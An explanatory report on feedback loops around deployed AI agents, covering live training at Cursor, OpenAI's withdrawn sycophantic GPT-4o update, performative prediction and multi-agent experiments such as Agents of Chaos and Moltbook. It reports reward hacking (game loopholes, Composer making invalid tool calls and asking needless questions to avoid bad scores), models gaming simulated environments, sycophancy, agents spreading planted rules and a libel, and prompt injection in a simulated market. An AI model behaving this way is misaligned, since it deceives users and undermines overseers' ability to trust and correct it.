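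| Model | Runs in which tweets tended to become more toxic | Rate of unsafe behavior with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity had no trend, it would rise in about half the runs by chance, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence by itself. The other three figures are well above half. The second column is harder to interpret because an agent might do something unsafe on its first attempt, before any feedback could influence it.

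Wan and colleagues reduced both rising toxicity and unsafe behavior without retraining the models. In their method, the model first listed a few safety constraints for the task, then produced several candidate actions, and an evaluator chose among them. For GPT-4, the share of runs with rising toxicity fell from 76% to 37%, and the rate of unsafe behavior fell from 22% to 7%. Instructing GPT-4 to put safety ahead of the goal lowered the share of runs with rising toxicity only to 70%, but the same instruction worked better than the full method on Qwen.

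All four models are now old. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested newer ones, but with games that had exploitable loopholes instead of tweets. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 long runs in which the record of earlier games stayed in the context. They often needed several wins and losses to discover a loophole, but once a model had used one, it almost always did so again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never exploited a loophole in this setup.

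A simpler explanation for the hacking that the paper calls "addictive" is that the context now contained a method that had worked. An agent with fixed weights can therefore find a loophole by trial and error, as long as it can see its earlier attempts. Clearing the context between tasks would remove the record of those attempts, along with everything useful the agent had found out.

### The user's approval as feedback

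When an agent asks for approval, the user's answer enters the context like any other result. It can include information that no tool provides, such as whether a client would mind a change of date. A bare "no" is about as useful as a bare error message, so a refusal helps more when it includes a reason the agent can act on, such as "No, she never flies before eight."

Getting a user's approval takes much longer than a tool call. If the user takes ten minutes to answer each of 100 requests, the agent spends almost 17 hours waiting. Circumstances can also change during the wait. By the time the user approves a meeting for ten on Friday, someone else may have taken the slot, so the scaffold should check the calendar again before it sends the invitation.

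Users make mistakes too. If an agent is 99% accurate on each of 100 steps, and a user reviews every step and catches half the errors, the success rate rises from 37% to only 61%, even if she never rejects a correct step. An error she approves also stays in the context, where it may make similar actions look acceptable later.

Accuracy alone doesn't predict how much reviewing an agent needs. Wang and colleagues cite READY, an evaluation in which two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

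In one experiment, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. An approval request can make such evidence easier to find. A user may quickly say yes to "Approve this flight?", but if the request also shows the arrival time next to the time of her first meeting, she can see at once that she would be late.

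## Feedback that changes the model

A user's correction can affect the agent after the task ends if the agent's developer uses it to train the model. This is a form of *behavioral feedback*, in which the results of past actions change the policy itself.

A model with weights θ takes action a in context c with probability π_θ(a | c). Training on past actions changes θ, so the model may act differently when it is given the same context again.

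In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues described behavioral feedback as a system's own trial and error. The 2023 definition by Gilbert and colleagues also covers updates that engineers make to fit a deployed system better to its surroundings. The wider definition suits language models because people at the company usually decide which responses to log, how to score them and when to release the updated model.

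### Four ways to learn from experience

People use "learning" to describe at least four arrangements, which differ in how soon an action affects later behavior and who can check what changed.

| Arrangement | What changes | Delay | Who can inspect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in simulated environments before release | the weights | none within training, but users' actions have no effect | the developer, and outsiders who test the released model |
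| Periodic retraining on logged use | the weights | weeks or months | the developer, and outsiders who test each release |
| Continuous training on live use | the weights | hours | mainly the developer, who may replace a version the same day |
| Memory | text that the scaffold adds to the context | the next step or session | the user, if the product shows her the notes |

Suppose the filing assistant puts a supplier's invoice among the newsletters and its user moves it to the right folder. If the developer trains only in simulation, her correction changes nothing. With periodic retraining, the developer logs the correction, which may influence a version released months later. With continuous training, the correction could make the same mistake slightly less likely for every user by that evening. With memory, the assistant can save a note about that supplier and file the next invoice correctly,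 but only for her.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the first arrangement. To make the coding model Composer 2.5, the company Cursor trained the open-weights model Kimi 2.5 further on code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its agent's scaffold. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is simulated and will then try tricks to get a better reward.

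Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that Claude remembers a user only by consulting stored text, which, unlike training, doesn't change its weights. Fixed weights make a model easier to test. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* observes that when a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, the results remain valid until the next update. If the weights change several times a day, the results soon apply to a version that is no longer in use.

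### Cursor's live training

Lambert asked in 2024 whether developers would train the models behind agents online, meaning while the agents are in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, now trains two of its models this way.

The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves her cursor. She accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained the training method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

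0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, based on the formula

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)],

where s is the state of the code, a is the model's action and R is the reward. Each update makes rewarded actions more probable and penalized ones less so. The average (E) is over actions chosen by the current model, so logs from an older version no longer fit. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and collect fresh responses before the next update. One such cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025, with the model handling more than 400 million requests a day.

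The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

By March 2026, Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they train on live use because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. A cycle takes about five hours.

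Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The first two gains are modest, and those metrics probably measure much the same thing as the reward. They are weaker evidence that the code improved, since a programmer may keep an edit without checking it.

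Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

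A quirk in the reward changed how often the agent asked its user clarifying questions, although nobody chose that change. This complicates Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users have work to finish and will object, whereas a simulated test just records a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. But that condition is hard to meet. Cursor's reward, for example, was still encouraging its agent to ask too many questions when the company caught the problem by monitoring the agent.

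### How far online training has spread

Coding tools suit this method unusually well. Cursor controls both the editor and the model, and Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. An email assistant may wait days for a reply, and its user might never learn that a clumsy refusal lost her a client. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as coding agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a finished result.

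Other developers can copy at least the simplest version. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source project RLinf, shows how to train a code-completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions. The method counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so the model is also trained on pauses that have nothing to do with the suggestion, such as when a programmer stops to answer the phone.

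Larger companies show signs of interest, but these are harder to interpret. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* describes weekly updates to xAI's model based on real-world use, but it is a vendor's blog post and so weak evidence for how xAI trains. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has since bought Cursor and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. That could mean anything from sharing data to using Cursor's live training.

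Even Cursor's method falls short of what researchers call *continual learning*, in which a system keeps gaining knowledge and skills from experience without losing old ones. Cursor trains one shared model on all its users' responses, so a single programmer's corrections barely affect it. The company is exploring versions for particular organizations. A major obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities a model already had.

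Researchers disagree about how hard continual learning will be to solve. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked what technical problem was most likely to prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, included a failure to solve continual learning in his answer, though he thought such a failure unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed with his answer. Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement-learning textbook, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

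The answer to Lambert's question is yes for some coding tools and, judging by public evidence, mostly no elsewhere. Pinning a model version is still sensible for a company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model, because the company has tuned its prompts and approval rules to that version. An update could make the assistant ask for approval less often or word its replies differently.

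### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Periodic retraining can also go wrong, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

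- *Thursday, April 24:* OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day.
- *Sunday, April 27:* After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- *Monday, April 28:* It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such models by having them answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much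 attention to short-term feedback.

A small change in weighting can make training favor a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The ratings may still be useful for catching plain mistakes.

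OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. Users' approval was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it had also helped train the model, so a flattering model could do well in both training and testing.

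OpenAI afterwards committed to treating behavior problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, even when the measurements look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The fault went undetected for about three days. In that time, a company on Cursor's five-hour cycle could release as many as 14 versions, each trained on responses to the one before. A short cycle allows faster corrections, but a fault that users enjoy could grow through several versions before anyone notices it. Cursor's count of dissatisfied messages wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault, because flattery might reduce the number of those messages.

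### Reward Reports

In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed that designers write a *Reward Report*, which documents what a system is trained to optimize, and revise it as the system changes. Established forms of documentation cover other things: model cards describe a trained model, and datasheets describe a dataset. Designers start a Reward Report before release and keep a changelog of each update, the reason for it and what they learned.

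Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and said would improve through conversation. They corresponded with its designers and drew on Meta's published documents.

| Section | What it covers | Entry for BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | who runs the system, and since when | Meta AI; training began on June 15, 2022 |
| Optimization intent | goals, measures and known failures | hold a conversation and improve from feedback while staying safe |
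| Institutional interface | who is affected and how they can object | users can downvote a message and comment on it, but have no other direct recourse |
| Implementation | the reward, the data and retraining | users' feedback joins the training data; Meta has not disclosed the retraining schedule |
| Evaluation | tests before and after release | ratings by paid testers and by users |
| System maintenance | when to revise the report, and the changelog | no specified triggers; no updates as of January 2023 |

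The exercise was most useful for showing what people outside Meta did not know, including how often the company would retrain the model and what would make it take the chatbot offline. The report also questioned whether the ratings reflected only exceptionally good or bad replies, since users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest version's messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic. Five months after releasing the chatbot, which was supposed to learn from its users, Meta had not yet updated it.

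The BlenderBot report had no updates to record, so it couldn't show how a changelog works. A hypothetical report on a traffic-control system does. The system's designers find that it earns less reward on a real highway than in simulation. They conclude that the simulated road is too short for stop-and-go traffic to develop, so they lengthen it from 500 to 800 meters and record the change.

A Reward Report on the GPT-4o update would have listed the new rating signal, the known ways it could fail, and measures to watch that were not part of the reward. Sycophancy was an obvious risk to include, since OpenAI had already discussed it, and listing it might have led someone to test for it. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to overrule the favorable results, which is the decision it got wrong.

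Continuous training raises a different problem, because nobody can write a thoughtful changelog entry for each update when updates come every five hours. A practical changelog would record changes to the reward and the tests, such as Cursor's decision to count broken tool calls as failures, and leave routine updates to an automatic log.

### Responsibility for behavior learned from users

Gilbert and colleagues show how behavioral feedback blurs the line between a product's design and its use. In their example, someone watches violent extremist videos on YouTube and the recommendation system learns to offer more of them, which raises the question of who is responsible for what that person sees next. Under strict liability, the producer is liable for the harm regardless of its intent. Under negligence, a court asks whether the producer acted irresponsibly when it could have foreseen and prevented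 the harm.

When a company trains one model on many people's responses, most of the responsibility should fall on the company. A user who presses a thumbs-up button doesn't know how much it will count or what other signals it will be weighed against, and she can't inspect the result. OpenAI accepted this after the GPT-4o update, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." Responsibility is more divided when an assistant stores memories. If the user of an email assistant tells it to remember that she never pays invoices on time, and can read and delete the note, she bears some responsibility for the late payments. A business that builds the assistant on another company's model is also partly responsible, particularly if it accepts new versions automatically without testing them.

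Gilbert and colleagues argue that Reward Reports would help courts by making harms easier to foresee and to trace to particular design choices. That may also discourage companies from writing them, because documenting a risk creates evidence that the company knew about it. If the reports are voluntary, companies are therefore likely to be least candid about the risks a court would most need to see documented.

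Gilbert and colleagues invited others to contribute reports to a public repository, but neither OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update nor Cursor's reports on live training use the format. They contain some of the same information. Cursor described two faults in its reward and how it corrected them, and OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. Neither company published the full set of reward signals or their weights.

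## Feedback through the world and other agents

In exogenous feedback, an agent has to work in a world that it has helped to change. In one example from Gilbert and colleagues, a recommendation system favors videos that hold viewers' attention. Creators may respond with outrage and conspiracy theories, which then make up more of the videos the system can recommend. "Exogenous" here means that the change happens outside the system's formal specification. The word usually describes something with an outside cause, but the system helps to cause this change.

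Distribution shift occurs when the data a system encounters differ from the data its developer prepared it for, whatever the reason. Suppose an airline redesigns its booking page and the all-accounts email assistant can no longer find the price. If the airline only wanted a new look, this is ordinary distribution shift, because the redesign would have happened without any agents. If the airline moved the price because assistants were checking it thousands of times an hour, it is exogenous feedback. The assistant's log would look the same in both cases. After an ordinary redesign, the developer can update the assistant and expect the fix to last for a while, but if agents caused the redesign, the update may provoke another one.

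### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a mathematical form. Machine learning usually assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D. In their framework the distribution depends on the parameters θ of the model in use, so they write it D(θ). The average loss the model will really suffer, its *performative risk*, is

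PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on example z. Changing θ now has two effects, because it changes both the model's answers and the examples it meets.

Developers rarely know how the world will respond, so they retrain. They deploy a model, collect the data it now meets, and fit the next model to those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

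A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the world responds to the model, so if the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The constant γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and a high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.

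Suppose the all-accounts assistant bids for resold concert tickets, and its developer trains it to bid what it expects rivals to bid. The rivals also watch the assistant, and their average bid becomes $10 plus ε times its bid. If the loss is squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold for ε is 1.

| ε | Bid at the start and after each of five retrainings | Where the bids settle |
|---|---|---|
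| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.50, 18.75, 19.38 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0, 10, 19, 27.10, 34.39, 40.95 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.40, 53.68, 74.42 | nowhere |

Below the threshold, the stable bid is 10/(1 − ε). The assistant comes within ten cents of it after 8 rounds at ε = 0.5, but takes 66 rounds at ε = 0.9. A developer who retrains weekly and looks only at the first month would see bids rise after every update in all three cases, and could easily mistake the slow approach to $100 at ε = 0.9 for growth without limit.

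A model can be stable without being good. At $20, the assistant forecasts its rivals' bids correctly, but they would have bid $10 on average if it had bid nothing. Its loss measures only forecast error, so retraining doesn't optimize for a cheaper outcome.

Stability doesn't even guarantee the most accurate forecasts. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts a biased coin, and the forecast increases the bias. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and ε is 0.1. The stable model forecasts 72.2%, which is exactly right. If a model forecasts 75% instead, the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. That forecast is slightly wrong, but its average squared error is lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because it has made the coin more predictable. A developer who rewards only accuracy therefore also rewards a model for making people more predictable.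 The gap here is tiny, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. This happens when ε is between half the threshold and the threshold, a range in which Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence.

Retraining can also make a system's outputs swing back and forth. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down a small road, which then jams. If the app learns from the jam and sends everyone to the main road, that road jams next.

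Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than using the latest round alone. Suppose the ticket assistant's rivals back off when it bids more, so that their average is 22 − 1.2 times its bid. Starting from $9, ordinary retraining gives bids of $11.20, $8.56 and $11.73, which swing ever wider around $10. If the developer trains on the last two rounds together, the bids are $11.20, $9.88, $9.35, $10.46 and $10.11, and they eventually settle at $10. Training on two rounds does not stop the upward spiral in the last row of the table.

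These theorems don't transfer directly to language-model agents. The training loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so there is no positive γ to put into the formula. Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the basic framework assumes the world's reaction depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. But in practice, a website that blocks an agent for flooding it with requests may keep the block long after the developer has restored the older version, which sent fewer requests.

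### Websites, open-source projects and decomp.dev

Showing exogenous feedback in practice requires evidence that agents changed something in the world and that the change then affected agents. An agent with a pinned model can be part of such a loop, since the world around it can still change.

Websites that block automated visitors are good evidence for the second link. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with agents on rented cloud servers, describes how an agent called Mira tried to download a paper from a public research archive. Instead of the paper, it received a 1.9-kilobyte file containing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. Another agent, Doug, had downloaded the same paper earlier that day and suggested a different URL on the same site, which worked. The evidence for the first link is weaker. Mira attributed the block to the archive's policy toward data-center IP addresses,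 which would catch any automated traffic, so the episode doesn't show that AI agents caused it. The loop would be complete if many agents learned the alternative URL and the archive then closed it.

Open-source projects could produce a similar loop, because agents can write patches very cheaply and maintainers have limited time to review them. Suppose a project receives more AI-written patches than its maintainers can read, and they start accepting patches only from people they know. Agents' acceptance rate would then fall even if their patches were good. A company that trained its model on which patches maintainers accept might end up with an agent that hides that it is an AI, and the maintainers would then need a stricter rule. Each step is plausible, but showing that the loop occurs would require records of why a project changed its rules and what the agents did next.

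There is better evidence for the first link in the case of decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because software can check the result against the original game. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that the site announced its closure on October 15, 2026, and blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. The effect on people is clear, but nobody has shown an effect on agents. Agents might do worse without volunteers to share methods and publish new examples, or they might no longer need the volunteers.

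### Agents meeting agents in a laboratory

In his Interconnects essay, Lambert asks what happens when agents meet other agents. He expects that one agent struggling to learn would look like buggy software, but that many agents "making their own marketplace of decisions" would be a different kind of internet and need far more oversight.

*Agents of Chaos* was an early test of agents with real tools. Each of its six OpenClaw agents ran on its own virtual machine with email, file storage and a command line. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents shared channels on the chat service Discord, and for two weeks twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. People started most of the agents' actions, so the cases need to be sorted by what people did and what the agents did.

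| Case | What a person did | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Endless conversation | told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages | kept going for at least nine days and designed a protocol for coordinating |
| Mistaken identity | told Ash to compare notes with Flux | Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and posted its source code |
| Planted rules | persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" kept in an editable document, then added harmful rules | Ash gave other agents the link |
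| False accusation | posed as Ash's owner and ordered it to spread a libel | little: Ash emailed its contacts, as ordered |
| Shared warning | asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file | Doug, which had refused, warned Mira, which had complied and now adopted a stricter policy |

The last case has the least human direction. The agents' owner had only reminded them to check their email. They then posted summaries of their work in a shared channel and began to discuss the request. The endless conversation used about 60,000 tokens in nine days, which is modest for software that runs all day, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers designed that conversation after an earlier scare in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other and the owner shut one of them down. They later learned that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents talking.

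The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. Their cases can't establish how often agents fail, or whether two agents fail more often than one. The researchers also recorded attacks that didn't work. When a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents, the agent decoded the instructions and refused.

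### A simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a more controlled test at Microsoft. Assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents sold for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all with invented data. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, the larger one 100 and 300. An assistant could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. Its customer's utility was

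U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is the value of the order, set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the business offers everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If a meal costs $10 on average, finding it for $9 at a restaurant with the requested parking gives a utility of $11. The same meal without parking gives −$9.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With an ordinary keyword search, the proprietary models did less well but still beat a rule that always chose the cheapest business with the right menu. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

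The assistants also strongly favored the first offer they received. It won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, while the third offer almost never won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the advantage was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). They expect businesses in such a market to invest in fast replies instead of better or cheaper service.

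That prediction describes exogenous feedback, but the experiment didn't include this feedback loop. Neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier rounds, so no business could become faster or neglect its cooking in response. The models are also old now, and even in 2025 they differed greatly in how easily businesses could manipulate them. Fake instructions in a business's description often captured all of the payments from GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every trick. The preference for early offers may have changed just as much since then.

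### Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring hostility to humanity. This looked like a direct answer to Lambert's question, on a scale no laboratory could match.

People were behind much of the spectacle on Moltbook. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that an unsecured database revealed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that anyone who got into the site's exposed software could post as any agent. Li then tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post irregularly. Li measured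 this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but give about 1.4.

Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the site's most famous phenomena to their first posters and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

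Timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement. Faulty software could make an agent post irregularly, and *Agents of Chaos* found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run. A spammer's script, on the other hand, can post at perfectly regular intervals. Two other signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's account, were not significantly associated with the timing scores.

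Li's main validation uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone aren't enough to determine how much of the activity humans prompted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that even an agent nobody prompts follows a person's instructions, because its owner writes the files that set its personality, opinions and posting rules.

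Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, asked instead whether the agents influenced one another. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found little conversation. Of the agents that started a thread, 91.4% never returned to it, and 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. An earlier study had found that agents formed communities around shared themes, but this study found every topic in roughly equal proportions in 92.5% of communities.

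The agents responded much more to the site than to each other. Each one regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to these instructions. Rate limits and content filters changed the agents' behavior at once. Advice to "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Posts per day halved after a redesign of the checklist on March 1.

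One feedback loop on Moltbook seems to have closed. Li found four accounts that together produced 32.1% of all comments, with timing coordinated to less than a second. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. The agents' activity had led the site to change its rules, which in turn changed what agents could do. However, Li describes these accounts as a bot farm, so the loop probably ran through the people who operated them.

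### Whether many agents create new risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of advanced agents create risks that no single agent poses, through miscoordination, conflict and collusion. One can test whether a failure is of this kind by imagining that all but one of the agents are replaced with recordings of their messages. If the failure disappears, it depends on the agents reacting to each other, but if it still occurs, it is a flaw in the remaining agent that another agent triggered.

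Several of the laboratory failures would still happen if people replaced the other agents. Flux misread its own messages, and it could have done so in a conversation with a person. This confusion required only a shared channel, not a second agent, although *Agents of Chaos* presents it as a failure unique to multi-agent communication. Ash would have spread the false accusation no matter who was on its contact list. The market assistants' preference for the first offer is also a flaw in each individual assistant.

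The planted rules are a mixed case because accepting rules from a stranger's document is a flaw in the individual agent, but other agents can spread the document to places the attacker never reached. If each agent that adopted the rules persuaded two more, the tenth step alone would add 1,024 agents. However, *Agents of Chaos* describes Ash passing on the link but does not describe another agent obeying the rules.

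Agents can also falsely reassure each other. A researcher pretended to be Doug and Mira's owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they had checked it by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of frauds together miss only 1%, but if both rely on the same account, they may still miss 10% while the owner believes she has two safeguards. Moltbook had this weakness on a larger scale, because editing one file could redirect many thousands of agents at once.

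The ticket auction passes the test completely. Recorded rivals would never raise their bids, so the assistant would match them after one round and stop. With live rivals and ε = 1.2, the bids rise without limit, although every forecast correctly describes the previous round. Hammond and colleagues' claim is therefore true in principle, and the trading algorithms of the 2010 flash crash show that it can be true in practice. The evidence for language-model agents is thinner. Experiments so far mostly show the flaws of single agents spreading or doing more harm when agents interact.

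Bansal and colleagues suggest a potentially more informative experiment, in which agents on both sides of a market learn over many rounds. Running it once with live rivals and once with recorded ones would measure how much of the harm comes from the interaction. Until someone does this, a developer who has tested an email assistant only with people and fixed websites knows little about how it will behave when the airline, the hotel and the client also have assistants.

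## Agents that keep running, and the case against full autonomy

In his Interconnects essay, Lambert predicted that the difference between an agent that books a trip and one that manages its user's mail indefinitely would become central to regulating agents.

How long an agent runs doesn't determine its autonomy. The all-accounts assistant could run for years and still ask its user to approve every payment (L4). An agent that books a trip might finish in five minutes and give its user no way to intervene except switching it off (L5).

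### Where a task ends

The obvious test is whether the task has a completion condition, meaning a state in which the work is done. "The user has a ticket to Chicago for Thursday" is a completion condition, but "the user's inbox is in order" is not, because the next message can undo it.

Some tasks are harder to classify. Suppose the user tells her assistant to renew a newspaper subscription every year as long as it costs less than $100. Each renewal has a clear result, but her instruction authorizes payments indefinitely. Or suppose the assistant books her flight and then schedules a run for the next day to check whether the fare has dropped. That run schedules another, so the checks may continue indefinitely even though each run ends.

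Every run of a language-model agent ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and an open-ended agent is a series of such runs. It is therefore more useful to ask what would end the agent's permission to act if its user did nothing.

| Task | What starts each run | What ends the permission if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Book Thursday's flight | the user's request | the purchase |
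| Renew a subscription under $100 | the renewal date | a price of $100 or more |
| Watch a fare and schedule the next check | the previous run | nothing, unless the developer sets a limit |
| Look after the mail | a new message | nothing |

The subscription may last forever, but it needs little supervision because it can't cost more than $99.99 a year. An agent's end date, like its autonomy, is partly a design decision. For example, the developer could make the fare-watching agent bounded by ending its permission on the day of departure.

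The longer an agent keeps running, the more likely it is to make a serious mistake, even if each run is very safe. An agent that starts every half hour runs 17,520 times a year. If each run has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in a year is about 83% (1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁵²⁰).

### How standing agents start, and what their users see

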